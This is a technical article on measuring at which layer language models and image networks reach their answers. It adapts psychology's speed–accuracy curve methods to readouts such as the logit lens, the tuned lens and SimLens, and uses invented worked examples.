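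People know that the tone is coming and may hurry, whereas decoding an answer at layer 12 doesn't change how the model processes the question. But people also practise answering at the tone, and most models have never had to produce an answer at layer 12. If the decoded answer is wrong, the model may not have worked out the right answer yet, or the decoding method may have missed it.

### Scoring the answer

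Decoding a layer usually gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The simplest score counts an answer as right if the most probable token is the right one, but this can greatly underrate intermediate layers. When Ma and colleagues decoded layer 16 of LLaMA-7B directly on yes-or-no questions, its accuracy was 0.0 percent. Guessing "yes" or "no" would have scored around 50 percent, so the decoded token was almost certainly something else.

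A forced choice ignores every token except the candidates. Hu and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one:

Δ(l) = log p(correct at layer l) − log p(wrong at layer l)

If Springfield has a probability of 6 percent after layer 20 and Chicago has 2 percent, then Δ is log 3, or about 1.1. The model is right at layer 20 if Δ is above zero, and accuracy at that layer is the share of questions it gets right. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 percent, as it would for a person choosing between two keys.

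The drawback is that a forced choice always selects an answer, even when the model favors neither. At layer 2, Springfield might have a probability of one in ten million and Chicago one in twenty million. Δ would be 0.7 and the answer would count as right, although the model would be far from giving either city as its answer. If such preferences persist until later layers add real evidence, up to half the questions will seem to have been decided in the first few layers.

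Hu and colleagues also compute Δ from only the first token of each answer. If two answers began with the same token, Δ would be zero at every layer. For final accuracy, they sum the log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so a model can be scored as correct even when its Δ at the last layer favours the wrong city.

A preference for certain words is a bigger problem. Chicago occurs in far more text than Springfield, so a readout that is biased towards frequent words will favour Chicago even before the model has processed the question. In one version of their task, Hu and colleagues put both cities in the prompt and averaged over the two orders, which cancels a preference for whichever city comes first but not a preference for Chicago.

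d′ solves this problem if the experiment has suitable control items. Suppose a model judges true statements ("Springfield is the capital of Illinois") and false ones ("Chicago is the capital of Illinois"). After layer 12, it favours "true" for 90 percent of the true statements and 70 percent of the false ones. After layer 24, it favours "true" for 90 percent of the true statements and 10 percent of the false ones. Accuracy on the true statements is unchanged, but d′ rises from 0.76 to 2.56 because the model distinguishes true statements from false ones better after layer 24.

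Models often answer every easy item correctly, so their d′ needs the correction that Bott and colleagues used for scores of 0 and 100 percent. With that correction, the maximum d′ depends on the number of items. A perfect score gives a d′ of 3.4 on 10 true and 10 false statements, and 4.5 on 40 of each. The easy and hard conditions therefore need equal numbers of items, or part of the difference between their asymptotes will come from the correction.

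### Where the variation comes from

A person asked the same question twice may take a different amount of time or give a wrong answer the second time. A forward pass with fixed weights and a fixed prompt gives the same probabilities every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. So what do the error bars on a model's curve represent?

Repeated measurements of a model most often differ in the question asked. Researchers can also reword the prompt, change the order of the options, or retrain the network from a different random starting point. When a model writes a reasoning trace, software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Changing the sampling seed, the number that starts the random generator, can then change both the trace and the answer. Each source of variation supports a different conclusion. Running one question with a hundred seeds shows only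 how reliably the model answers that question. Ten wordings of each of 42 questions do not provide 420 independent questions, and the answers at 32 layers of one forward pass are not 32 independent observations. Researchers who estimate uncertainty by resampling should therefore resample whole questions, keeping all the layers and wordings of each question together.

The lack of trial-to-trial variation also changes the meaning of the rate β. In people, β reflects how much finishing times vary, including from one trial to the next. If a model always settles the Illinois question at layer 20, its curve can rise gradually only because other questions settle at other layers. Suppose ten easy questions all settle at layer 15, and ten hard ones settle one by one at layers 11 to 20. The easy curve jumps at layer 15 and the hard one climbs slowly, although the hard questions settle only half a layer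 later on average. A researcher who interpreted the slow climb as slow processing would be wrong about the five hard questions that settle no later than the easy ones.

### Reading an answer from an intermediate layer

After the last layer, a language model rescales its state and multiplies it by a matrix W, which gives every token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same procedure to an earlier state h:

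p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's own rescaling step. The lens needs no training and amounts to pretending that all the later layers add nothing.

Later layers may add a great deal that is unrelated to the question. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that these layers may add a similar vector to every input, which the logit lens leaves out, and that the format of the states drifts from layer to layer. Either problem can hide an answer that is already there, so that it seems to arrive late. On one passage of text, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of two other models, the lens's top prediction was often the last token the model had read.

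The logit lens also gives some tokens more probability than the model's final output does, so the right answer can appear too early if it is one of those tokens. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias as the gap between the average probabilities from the lens and those from the model's last layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the gap between the final outputs of two models from one family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, was 0.0068 bits.

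Belrose and colleagues' alternative, the tuned lens, first translates the state into the format of the last layer:

p = softmax(W · norm(Ah + b))

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. Researchers leave the model unchanged and adjust A and b on a large amount of ordinary text until the lens's probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones. The tuned lens produced sensible predictions at much earlier layers than the logit lens did, and with much less bias.

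The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it picks up any clue to that output, including clues that the model itself turns into an answer only several layers later. This can make answers appear too early. A poorly trained lens can make them appear too late. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) reports that the 2025 version of the tuned-lens paper describes the lenses its authors had released, which other researchers had been using, as severely undertrained.

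Image classifiers sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, so researchers can decode them by comparing states directly. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, used nearest-neighbour probes. They stored the state of every training image at a given layer, found the 30 stored states closest to that of a new image, and took the most common class:

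answer(h) = most common class among the 30 training states nearest to h

If only a small part of the state encodes the class, differences in the rest will dominate the distances between states, and the answer will appear late. The answer can appear early if images of one class look alike, because their neighbours then share a class before the network has processed them. Baldock and colleagues assign such images a depth of zero.

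They deliberately chose this crude probe because a more flexible one would have made every training image look settled almost at the start. Logistic regression, which fits weights to separate the classes, could separate the entire training set after the network's first processing step, a convolution.

Exit heads are small classifiers that engineers attach to intermediate layers, often so that a network can stop early:

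p = softmax(Vh + c)

Each layer gets its own V and c. If researchers train a head on correct answers, it may learn to do part of the task itself and produce the answer too early. A head with too little training will produce it too late. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new output matrix for every layer took far more data than training A and b, and often gave worse predictions. Some engineers train the heads together with the whole network, which pushes its early layers to produce answers sooner. Measurements on such a network are accurate for it, but they don't show how early the answer would be available in an ordinary one.

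SimLens, the readout that Ma and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets the model do the rest of the work. At a chosen layer l, it discards all the tokens except the start token, which opens every input, and the last token of the prompt, where the answer is due. It then runs these two through the remaining layers:

(start, last) after layer L = layers l + 1 to L applied to (start, last) after layer l

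The model's normal output stage turns the result into an answer. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, LLaMA-7B's accuracy with SimLens rose above chance at layer 14 and matched the full model's by layer 18. With the logit lens, accuracy began to improve only at layer 21. Newer models showed the same pattern when Ma and colleagues scored only the candidate answers. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, SimLens was nearly 40 percentage points more accurate than the logit lens.

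An answer that SimLens gives "at layer 14" has still passed through all 32 layers. By layer 14, the last token has collected enough information from the rest of the question for the remaining layers to produce the answer. SimLens therefore tends to underestimate the layer at which the model has its answer. It can also overestimate it, if the later layers still need information from a word that SimLens has discarded.

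With this readout, arithmetic and layers can also give quite different measures of time. Applied at layer 24 of LLaMA-7B on ARC, SimLens uses about 79 percent of the arithmetic of a full run, because running only two tokens through the remaining layers takes little arithmetic. A researcher counting FLOPs would say that the model stopped about a fifth of the way from the end, although it took as many serial steps as a full run.

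### Decodable and used

Suppose a readout finds "Springfield" at layer 10. The model may have retrieved the capital by then. Or the hidden state may contain only "Illinois", and the readout may have learned during its own training that hidden states containing "Illinois" usually lead to "Springfield". In that case the readout retrieved the capital, and the model may not do so until layer 20.

One way to guard against this is to test a readout on capitals that were absent from its training. That is easy with a small probe but almost impossible with a tuned lens, whose training text probably mentions most capitals. It also helps to train the readout on the model's output instead of the truth. Belrose and colleagues note that this removes the incentive to extract information beyond what the model has learned, so the lens is not trained to correct the answer when the model outputs Chicago. However,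 the lens can still compute the model's answer from an earlier layer, before the model itself has computed it.

Belrose and colleagues directly tested whether a model relies on the same directions in a state (combinations of its numbers) as the tuned lens. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then erased them in the model by setting them to their average values and measured the change in the model's final output. At layer 18 of the 24-layer model Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model.

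This is good evidence that the tuned lens mostly relies on features the model also uses. It does not show that the model was using a particular answer at a particular layer, because the correlation covers directions averaged over a large sample of text. In a smaller model, Belrose and colleagues also checked whether an intervention shifted the lens's and the model's outputs in the same way. The two agreed less well at early layers, which is a problem for studies of timing because claims that an answer arrives early depend on those layers.

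### Settling layer

A full set of readouts gives one value per layer for every question. Researchers usually reduce these values to a single number, and the choice of number affects what they can conclude.

Baldock and colleagues define the settling layer, which they call prediction depth, as the earliest layer from which every later readout agrees with the network's final answer. Using the true answer instead, they explain, would require a separate rule for images that the network gets wrong, whereas their definition gives every input a settling layer. Belrose and colleagues adapted the measure to language models by treating the most probable token as the model's answer.

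The settling layer depends heavily on the last layers. If the top token is "Springfield" from layer 14 onwards, except at layer 30, the settling layer is 31 instead of 14.

Whether harder examples appear to settle later also depends on the readout. Belrose and colleagues compared the layer at which each example settled with the training step after which the model's answer to it stopped changing. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same, examples that the model learned later also settled later according to the tuned lens (rank correlation 0.59), but earlier according to the logit lens (−0.34).

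### Time to decision and change of mind

Hu and colleagues' time to decision is similar, but it uses the correct answer. They describe it as the time at which the model begins consistently to prefer the correct answer to the wrong one. In symbols, that is

time to decision = min{k : Δ(l) ≥ 0 for every l ≥ k}

The May 2025 version has max where this formula has min, and its wording, "the last layer at which all subsequent log-odds are non-negative", contains the same mistake. In a six-layer model whose Δ runs −0.5, −2, −1, 0.5, 1.5, 3, the correct answer is ahead from layer 4 onwards, so the minimum is 4. The maximum is 6, because layer 6 also meets the condition. With max, every question that the model ends up getting right would have a time to decision equal to the number of layers. Hu and colleagues report averages that differ between types of question, so they must have used a different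 formula from the printed one, presumably with min.

If the model never prefers the correct answer, time to decision is set to L, the number of layers. Neither rule strictly covers a model that prefers Springfield from layer 10 to layer 20 and then goes back to Chicago.

Their other measure, change of mind, is about size. Let m be the lowest value that Δ reaches at any layer, which is the strongest preference for the wrong answer. If m is zero or more, change of mind is 0. Otherwise,

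change of mind = min(0, Δ(L)) − m

In the six-layer example, m is −2 and the final Δ is positive, so change of mind is 0 − (−2) = 2. The name can mislead, because a model that never switches to the correct city can also score above zero. If Δ falls to −5 and recovers to −2, change of mind is 3, although the readout favours the wrong city throughout. Change of mind will also be positive if the readout favours Chicago at layer 3 only because of the early bias towards frequent words, even if the model never processed Chicago as a possible answer.

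### Resolution depth

Both time to decision and the settling layer depend on a single crossing point. Riccio and Maturo wanted a measure that used the whole path, to test whether the words that models predict late are also words that people read slowly. They start from surprisal, s = −log p, which is high when the model gives the word that actually occurs a low probability. With readout 0 taken before the first layer and readout L after the last, resolution depth is

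D = Σ v(i) × |s(i) − s(i−1)| / Σ |s(i) − s(i−1)|, where v(i) = (i − ½)/L

Each v(i) is the midpoint of layer i on a scale from 0 to 1. D is thus the average position of the changes in surprisal, with large changes counting for more. Here is a made-up word in a four-layer model:

| Layer | Surprisal before and after | Change | Midpoint v | Change × v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 9 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
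| 2 | 9 to 8 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 8 to 3 | 5 | 0.625 | 3.125 |
| 4 | 3 to 2 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Total | | 8 | | 4.5 |

D is 4.5/8, or 0.56. A word whose surprisal runs 10, 4, 3, 2.5, 2 starts and ends at the same values but has a D of only 0.23, because most of its change comes in the first layer. When surprisal only falls, D also equals the area between the path and its final value, divided by the largest possible area.

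Riccio and Maturo chose an average instead of a threshold because most words reached the threshold near the end of the network. Surprisal under the tuned lens keeps changing until the last layer, and across their ten models, 60 to 89 percent of words completed 90 percent of that change only in the top fifth of the network.

D also has weaknesses. It counts movements in both directions, so a late change in surprisal raises D even if later layers reverse it. A word whose surprisal goes 10, 2, 2, 2, 2 has a D of 0.13, while one that goes 10, 2, 2, 5, 2 has a D of 0.39. An artefact in the first readout can lower D. GPT-2 and some other models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to write them out, so the logit lens starts with an extremely high surprisal for the next word. The large drop at the first layer then pulls D towards zero. If a model never finds the correct answer, the answer's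 surprisal may hardly change, so D depends on small fluctuations.

Riccio and Maturo also ran a check that would suit any measure of timing. They shuffled the intermediate readouts and recalculated D. It no longer predicted reading times, so its predictive ability had depended on the order of the layers. Average surprisal over all layers cannot pass this check, because shuffling doesn't change an average. The same is true of the measures that Hu and colleagues obtain by adding up a quantity such as uncertainty over all layers. Both kinds of measure may be useful indicators of difficulty, but they don't measure timing.

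### Errors that look like delays

Setting time to decision to L when the model never prefers the correct answer can make errors alone look like a delay. For example, if a 32-layer model solves ten easy questions at layer 12, their average time to decision is 12. If it also solves six of ten hard questions at layer 12 but fails the other four, those four each get a value of 32, and the average for the hard questions is (6 × 12 + 4 × 32)/10 = 20.

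The hard questions seem to need eight more layers, even though every question the model solved took 12. Each additional failure in ten questions adds two layers to the average here. Since hard questions are by definition the ones that models fail more often, the measure will tend to show a delay even if harder inputs only cause more errors.

Statisticians call a time censored if the study ended before the event happened. Treating the end of the study as the time of the event is a well-known mistake. The table compares the example with a model that really is slower, solving all ten hard questions but only at layer 20.

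| | Easy questions | Hard questions, more errors | Hard questions, slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | All ten solved at layer 12 | Six solved at layer 12, four never | All ten solved at layer 20 |
| Average, failures counted as 32 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Average of solved questions only | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Median, failures counted as 32 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Share solved by layer 12 | 100% | 60% | 0% |
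| Share solved by layer 32 | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The average with failures counted as 32 is the only row that cannot tell the two kinds of hard question apart.

Leaving out the failures is the simplest fix, but it can hide a real delay. If a model is running out of layers, it will fail on the questions that need the most processing. Suppose ten hard questions need 20, 24, 28, 30, 31, 32, 36, 40, 44 and 50 layers, an average of 33.5. A 32-layer model solves only the first six, which need an average of 27.5.

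The arbitrary value of 32 doesn't affect the median as long as the model solves more than half the questions. If the model solves fewer than half, the median jumps to 32.

Baldock and colleagues' definition avoids the problem by measuring how long the network takes to reach its own answer, right or wrong. Researchers then have to report right and wrong answers separately, because a model may settle quickly on the wrong answer, Chicago, for reasons unrelated to how long it takes to reach the right one, Springfield.

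Hu and colleagues partly control for errors when they use their measures to predict human behaviour. Their statistical models already include the final log-odds, so time to decision has to improve the predictions beyond what the log-odds provide. This removes some of the effect of failures but perhaps not all of it, because time to decision jumps to L when the final log-odds drop below zero, and a linear adjustment cannot capture that jump. Their simpler comparison of average times between question types does not control for errors.

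The best remedy is to plot the share of questions the model has solved by each layer instead of averaging the times. Failures then lower the curve's final level, and delays shift it to the right. Researchers can also report a single number for speed on the solved questions, alongside the share solved.

Even this plot cannot distinguish a question that the model would never solve from one that needed 40 layers, because both are unsolved at layer 32. If the plot's curve has been flat since layer 12, a few more layers of the same kind would probably not have helped. A curve that is still climbing at layer 32 suggests that the model needed more layers to solve some of the questions.

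## Fitting the curves and deciding between the explanations

A readout at every layer of a 32-layer model gives 32 accuracy scores for the easy questions and 32 for the hard ones, which can be plotted as two curves. The hard curve should be flatter if harder questions only cause more errors, and should rise at later layers if they make the model compute more. Real data are noisy, and several common analysis choices can make one pattern look like the other.

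### From questions to fitted curves

The researcher begins with two sets of questions that differ in difficulty but match as closely as possible in everything else, including length, how common the answers are, and the numbers of true and false statements. The definition of difficulty must not depend on the model's answers. If a researcher calls a question hard because the model got it wrong, the curve for hard questions will end lower, whatever caused the errors. The number of relations in a family story and the share of people who know the answer are safer measures.

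The false statements must be chosen as carefully as the true ones. Foraker and colleagues stress that people should be able to reject an unacceptable sentence only by carrying out the process under study. A model could reject "Madrid is the capital of Illinois" because Madrid is in Spain, without ever retrieving the capital of Illinois. It couldn't reject "Chicago is the capital of Illinois" that way, because Chicago is in Illinois.

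The deadlines should range from one so short that accuracy is at chance to one so long that more time no longer helps. *SATBench* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2022) had problems at both ends of this range. It tested 148 people and several image-recognition networks on sorting photographs into 16 categories. People answered at a beep 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 ms after the photograph appeared, and each network answered at five successive steps. One network, MSDNet, was almost as accurate at its first step as at its last. The researchers had added a point at step zero, where they assumed chance accuracy (6.25 percent), so nearly the whole rise lay between that assumed point and the first measured one, and no fit could show when the rise began or how fast it was. People were considerably more accurate without a deadline than at the latest beep. They may not have reached their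 plateau by then, though Subramanian and colleagues think that listening for the beep also distracted them.

Each deadline in that study also used a different set of images, so an unusually easy set could have distorted the curve. Unlike people, a network with fixed weights doesn't remember images it has already seen, so researchers can give it the same questions at every deadline.

Measuring a person's speed–accuracy curve usually takes six to eight deadlines with 100 trials each, according to *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions* (Baek and Park, 2023). Baek and Park developed software that picks the most informative deadline as the experiment goes on. The best deadline for an easy condition may reveal almost nothing about a hard one, where people are still guessing, so the software adds up the expected information from both.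 This problem doesn't arise when a model's layers serve as the deadlines, because one forward pass supplies all 32. It does arise when written reasoning is cut short, because the model must produce a new answer for each cut.

The researcher then computes d′ at each layer and fits the exponential curve from the human experiments, with layers in place of seconds. The two sets of questions can have the same value or different values for each of the curve's three parameters, which gives eight versions. In the version psychologists call 1λ-1β-1δ, both sets share the same asymptote (λ), rate (β) and intercept (δ). In 2λ-1β-1δ only the asymptotes differ, as the more-errors explanation predicts. In 1λ-1β-2δ only the intercepts differ, which is the simplest form of the extra-computation explanation.

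The order in which researchers compare the eight versions can affect which one they select. Forward selection starts from the simplest version and adds parameters, while backward selection starts from the fullest and removes them. In Logačev and Bozkurt's simulations with one answer per trial, forward selection was better at detecting real differences in asymptote and intercept, and backward selection was better at detecting those in rate. They suspect this is because both procedures left the rate until last. It is safer to choose the order before seeing the data, or to estimate all six parameters at once and report the uncertainty in each difference.

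Measures of overall fit are little help in choosing between closely matched explanations. *The structure-sensitivity of memory access* reports an experiment on Mandarin sentences in which a fit with separate intercepts explained 98.6 percent of the variation in d′ and a fit with separate rates explained 98.5 percent, both adjusted for the number of parameters. As with the elephant sentences, we can't tell from that experiment whether d′ for the slower sentences started rising later or rose more slowly.

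To estimate uncertainty, the researcher draws whole questions at random, with replacement, to make a new sample of the same size, keeping any matched pairs of easy and hard questions together. Refitting the curves to a thousand such samples gives a thousand estimates of the difference in δ, and the middle 95 percent of them form a confidence interval. The usual significance tests for nested curves would greatly exaggerate the evidence because they treat neighbouring layers as independent.

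The last step is to test the versions on questions that played no part in the fitting. A natural score is the probability that a fitted curve gives to the new answers. If the curve predicts a proportion p correct at some layer, and the model gets r of n new questions right there, the logarithm of that probability is, apart from a constant,

r log p + (n − r) log(1 − p)

and the researcher adds this up over the layers. An extra parameter helps with new questions only if the difference it describes exists in them too.

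*Comparative Analysis of Biologically Relevant Response Curves in Gene Expression Experiments* describes fitting curves to every other time point and checking them at the points in between. Doing the same with a model's layers would show whether the exponential has the right shape. It wouldn't show whether the delay exists outside the sample, because the data at the fitted and omitted layers come from the same questions.

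### An invented example

This example uses invented values for a 32-layer model that judges statements as true or false. On easy statements, its curve has λ = 3.0, β = 0.25 per layer and δ = 12. Hard set A only causes more errors, so λ falls to 1.8 while β and δ stay the same. Hard set B needs extra computation, so only δ changes, rising to 18. The table gives d′ at four layers, with its share of each set's asymptote in brackets.

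| Layer | Easy | Hard set A (more errors) | Hard set B (extra computation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.90 (63%) | 1.14 (63%) | 0.00 (0%) |
| 20 | 2.59 (86%) | 1.56 (86%) | 1.18 (39%) |
| 24 | 2.85 (95%) | 1.71 (95%) | 2.33 (78%) |
| 32 | 2.98 (99%) | 1.79 (99%) | 2.91 (97%) |

If the researcher measures only the layer at which d′ reaches 1.5, the result is 14.8 for the easy set, 19.2 for set A and 20.8 for set B. Both hard sets look delayed, by 4.4 and 6 layers, although the model processes set A in the same way and at the same speed as the easy set. Set A reaches 1.5 later because 1.5 is five sixths of its asymptote but only half of the easy set's. Time to decision, and any other measure based on reaching a fixed level of accuracy or confidence, can also make a lower asymptote look like a delay.

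The shares in brackets separate the two. At every layer, set A has completed the same share of its total rise as the easy set, while set B is far behind until near the final layer. Changing the criterion also separates them. At a d′ of 1.0, set B is still 6 layers behind the easy set, but set A's apparent delay shrinks from 4.4 layers to 1.6. At a d′ of 2.0, set A never reaches the criterion.

The shares depend on how the researcher scores accuracy, though. Baek and Park fit the exponential to the proportion of correct answers instead of d′:

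p(t) = 0.5 + λ(1 − exp(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, otherwise 0.5

If the invented model has no preference for "true" or "false", a d′ of 3.0 corresponds to 93 percent correct and a d′ of 1.8 to 82 percent. On the percent-correct scale, the easy set has completed 76 percent of its rise above chance by layer 16, and set A only 68 percent. Set A now looks slightly slow only because the scale has changed from d′ to percent correct.

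The right scale depends on how the model reaches its answers. If evidence builds up gradually on every question, d′ is the better choice. If each question is either solved or still a guess, proportion correct is better because it rises in step with the share solved, while d′ would make a set with more errors look slightly faster than it is. Researchers rarely know which is true, so they should fit both scales and distrust any difference in speed that appears on only one. Set B's difference appears on both, since its d′ of zero at layer 16 means guessing on either scale.

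Easy questions can also bias the fitted estimates. Baek and Park warn that this happens when accuracy approaches 100 percent, which people seldom reach under time pressure but models often do. An easy set is therefore more useful if the model makes a few mistakes on it than if it answers every question correctly.

### When the network runs out of layers

An experimenter who suspects that people haven't finished by the last tone can add a later one, but a standard 32-layer transformer has no later layer to measure. If hard set C has the same asymptote and rate as the easy set but a δ of 28, its d′ at layer 32 is 1.90, close to set A's 1.79. Judged by final accuracy alone, the two sets would seem to be the same kind of problem. Twelve more layers of the same kind would raise set C to 2.95 but set A only to 1.80.

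| Layer | 24 | 28 | 30 | 31 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A (more errors) | 1.71 | 1.77 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.79 |
| Set C (cut off) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.18 | 1.58 | 1.90 |

The last few layers distinguish between the explanations. Set C gains 0.31 in d′ between layers 31 and 32, while set A gains less than 0.01. The easy set is a useful check because its d′ should be flat by then. If it also jumps, the readout is probably the cause, since decoding gets easier as the state approaches the last layer's format.

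Fitting a curve to set C gives a poor estimate of the level it would end at. Between layers 29 and 32, a curve with λ = 2.4 and β = 0.35 stays within 0.1 of the true curve, and so does one with λ = 4.0 and β = 0.17. We can tell from the data that set C starts late and is still climbing, but not whether it would end below, level with or above the easy set.

The usual safeguard, fixing λ at the average of the last few d′ values, makes this worse. For set C, the last three values average 1.55. A researcher who fixed λ at 1.55 would build a lower asymptote into the fit and report that the model made more errors, when the curve had only been cut off.

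Another test uses a series of increasingly hard questions. Suppose each relation added to a family story delays the intercept by four layers, from 12 to 16, 20, 24 and 28. The final d′ would then be 2.98, 2.95, 2.85, 2.59 and 1.90. Final accuracy would fall only slightly at first, then steeply once the network had too few layers left to finish the processing. If longer stories only caused more errors, final accuracy would fall but the intercept would stay the same. A researcher can therefore look for the delay in the middle of the series, where the curves still have enough layers left to level off.

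The most direct test is to give the model more steps, through extra loops, a written trace or a deeper network. A deeper network usually has more weights too, so it may be more accurate only because it has stored more capitals. Its higher accuracy is evidence of a cut-off only if its curve on the hard questions keeps rising past the depth where the shallower network ends.

A flat curve suggests that the model has finished processing most of the hard questions, but not necessarily all of them. If most need 15 layers and the rest need 50, d′ will level off well before layer 32, and the unfinished questions will look like ordinary errors.

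### What averages and selection can create

A curve can be smooth even if the model solves each question abruptly. Suppose the model's answer to each question switches from a guess to the right answer at a single layer, and about 22 percent of the still unsolved questions switch at each layer after layer 12. The share solved then follows an exponential with a rate of 0.25 per layer, just as it would if the model approached every answer gradually.

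The distribution of log-odds at a middle layer can distinguish the two explanations. If each question switches abruptly from unsolved to solved, the log-odds at layer 16 should form two clumps, one for solved questions and one for the rest. If evidence accumulates gradually, the log-odds should form a single clump that moves towards the right answer from layer to layer.

This check has already changed how one result in people is interpreted. In an experiment by Rafiei and Rahnev, judgments of tilted patches under time pressure seemed to contradict the diffusion model. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects can be explained by a diffusion/fast-guess mixture model* reports a reanalysis of their data, which found that under the highest time pressure, participants sometimes pressed a random key as soon as the patch appeared. Their answers within 300 ms were no more accurate than chance.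 The middling accuracy came from a mixture of these guesses and real decisions, so a model of a single process was bound to fit the data badly.

A hard set can also contain two kinds of question. If half behave like easy questions and half start improving 12 layers later, average accuracy rises above chance at layer 12, climbs about halfway, levels off, and climbs again after layer 24. An exponential fitted to these points would have roughly the original intercept and a slower rate, which describes neither half.

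Psychologists limit this sort of distortion by fitting each participant separately, as in *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism*. Researchers who test several models should likewise fit each model separately. A single question is harder to fit because it gives only one right or wrong answer at each layer, but researchers can reword it many times and check whether the versions all switch at about the same layer.

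Relations between averages can also differ from relations within individuals. Davidson and Martin analysed how 22 Spanish speakers recalled newly learned Basque words. For almost every person, quicker answers were more often right, but across people, average speed was only weakly related to average accuracy, if at all. Similarly, if harder types of question have later settling layers on average, it doesn't follow that the questions that settle later within a type are harder for the model.

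Keeping only the questions that the model finally answers correctly sets both curves to 100 percent at layer 32 and removes the evidence for the more-errors explanation. It can also create an apparent delay. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 hard two-choice questions by layer 24, at the same layers as easy ones, and guesses on the other 40. About 20 of the guesses are right at layer 32 by luck, so 80 questions remain. If guesses at layer 24 are unrelated to guesses at layer 32, only about 10 of those 20 lucky answers were already right at layer 24. Accuracy on the remaining questions therefore rises from 70 out of 80 at layer 24 to 80 out of 80 at layer 32, which looks like late processing, even though accuracy on all 100 questions is 80 percent at both layers.

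Selection can equally hide a delay, as it does with average settling times. Keeping every question in the curve avoids both errors.

### Uneven layers

Layers don't all do the same amount of work, which affects the exponential fit more than the comparisons between sets. If layers 18 to 22 of a model contribute almost nothing, for example, all the curves will be nearly flat there and the exponential will fit badly. But if the easy set and set A have completed the same share of their total rise at every layer, they will still match however we stretch or squeeze the layer axis. If set B lags behind the easy set, it will still lag, because stretching the axis doesn't change which curve is ahead.

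The estimated size of the delay isn't reliable, and the distinction between a late start and a slow climb is just as unreliable. If later layers contribute less, a delay of equal length for every question will look like a change in rate. Researchers can reasonably conclude that answers to hard questions arrive later without saying whether the start or the rate is responsible.

Comparisons between networks, or between networks and people, are less reliable because the steepness of a network's curve depends partly on what the researchers chose to call a step. Subramanian and colleagues defined a step separately for each network. It was a pass through the loop for a convolutional recurrent network and the next exit head for MSDNet. They then matched the five steps to the five beeps, although the first two beeps were 400 ms apart and the others 200 ms. They found that the steepness of the human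 curves hardly changed as they blurred the images or added noise, even though the highest accuracy fell. The steepness of the networks' curves varied more. It still makes sense to compare a network with itself at different levels of noise, because its steps stay the same.

The human result is only weak evidence for the more-errors explanation. The steepness measure averages how sharply the slope changes along the curve, so a curve that levels off lower at the same relative speed will tend to score lower. Equal steepness therefore doesn't imply an equal rate β. The accuracy people reached without a deadline also makes their true asymptotes uncertain.

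### Accuracy that falls again

The exponential curve can only rise and level off. Suppose d′ on a hard set climbs to 2.4 at layer 22 and then falls to 1.8 at layer 32, because later layers replace some right answers with wrong ones. A fitted exponential would settle at about 2, and the researcher would report a lower asymptote at normal speed, missing the earlier peak and the decline. Human time courses sometimes reverse too, as in a 1989 study by Ratcliff and McKoon.

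Other curves can rise and then fall. *Analysing data from the psycholinguistic visual-world paradigm* describes one for eye-tracking, the double Gaussian, which suits cases where people look briefly at a wrong picture and then look away. The paper also recommends comparing the fitted curves with the data before running any tests. Here, a plot of d′ against layer would show the problem.

A simpler solution is to report the peak and the final value separately. But the highest of 32 noisy values is probably high partly by luck, so accuracy will seem to fall after it even if nothing has changed. To avoid this, the researcher should use half of the questions to find the peak layer and the other half to measure d′ at that layer and at the last one.

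### When no difference appears

As in experiments on people, an experiment may find no difference in speed only because it was too small. In the invented example, a delay of one layer would lower d′ at layer 16 by 0.31. With 100 true and 100 false statements in each set, the difference between the sets typically varies by about 0.3 by chance. The other layers add less information than their number suggests, because their results overlap so much. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 would take roughly nine times as many statements.

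A power analysis like the one by Logačev and Bozkurt, whose code is public, shows in advance what an experiment could detect. Simulating answers requires guessing how successive answers depend on one another, but with a model we can use real answers instead. We split the easy questions in half at random and shift one half by two layers, so that the answer recorded for layer 20 is the one the model gave at layer 18. An analysis that usually misses this artificial delay would usually miss a real one. Simulated answers from known curves can still show whether the fit recovers the parameters that produced them, which Pankratz and colleagues checked for their own method.

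An equivalence test can provide evidence that any delay is too small to matter. The researcher first decides how small that is, say two layers. If the 90 percent interval for the delay lies entirely between −2 and +2 layers, the data support the claim that any delay is shorter than two layers, with a risk of error of about 5 percent. If the interval runs from −1 to 5 layers, a conventional test would find no significant difference because the interval includes zero, but the data would still be compatible with a delay large enough to matter.

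The best quantity to test is δ + 1/β, the layer by which accuracy has made 63 percent of its total rise. It increases if accuracy starts rising later or rises more slowly, whereas testing δ alone could miss a delay that appears in the fit as a lower rate. In the example, δ + 1/β is 16 for the easy set and set A, and 22 for set B.

The table lists what a researcher can conclude about a single model from each pattern, provided the questions match and a second readout gives the same pattern.

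| Pattern | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The hard curve levels off lower, the shares of the asymptote match at every layer, and an equivalence test rules out a delay that matters | More errors |
| Both curves level off at the same height, but the hard one arrives later, also on held-out questions | Extra computation, in the sense that correct answers become available at later layers |
| The hard curve arrives later and levels off lower, and both are flat well before the last layer | Both explanations hold |
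| The hard curve starts late and is still climbing at the last layer | Extra computation, with a cut-off. Whether there are also more errors cannot be decided |
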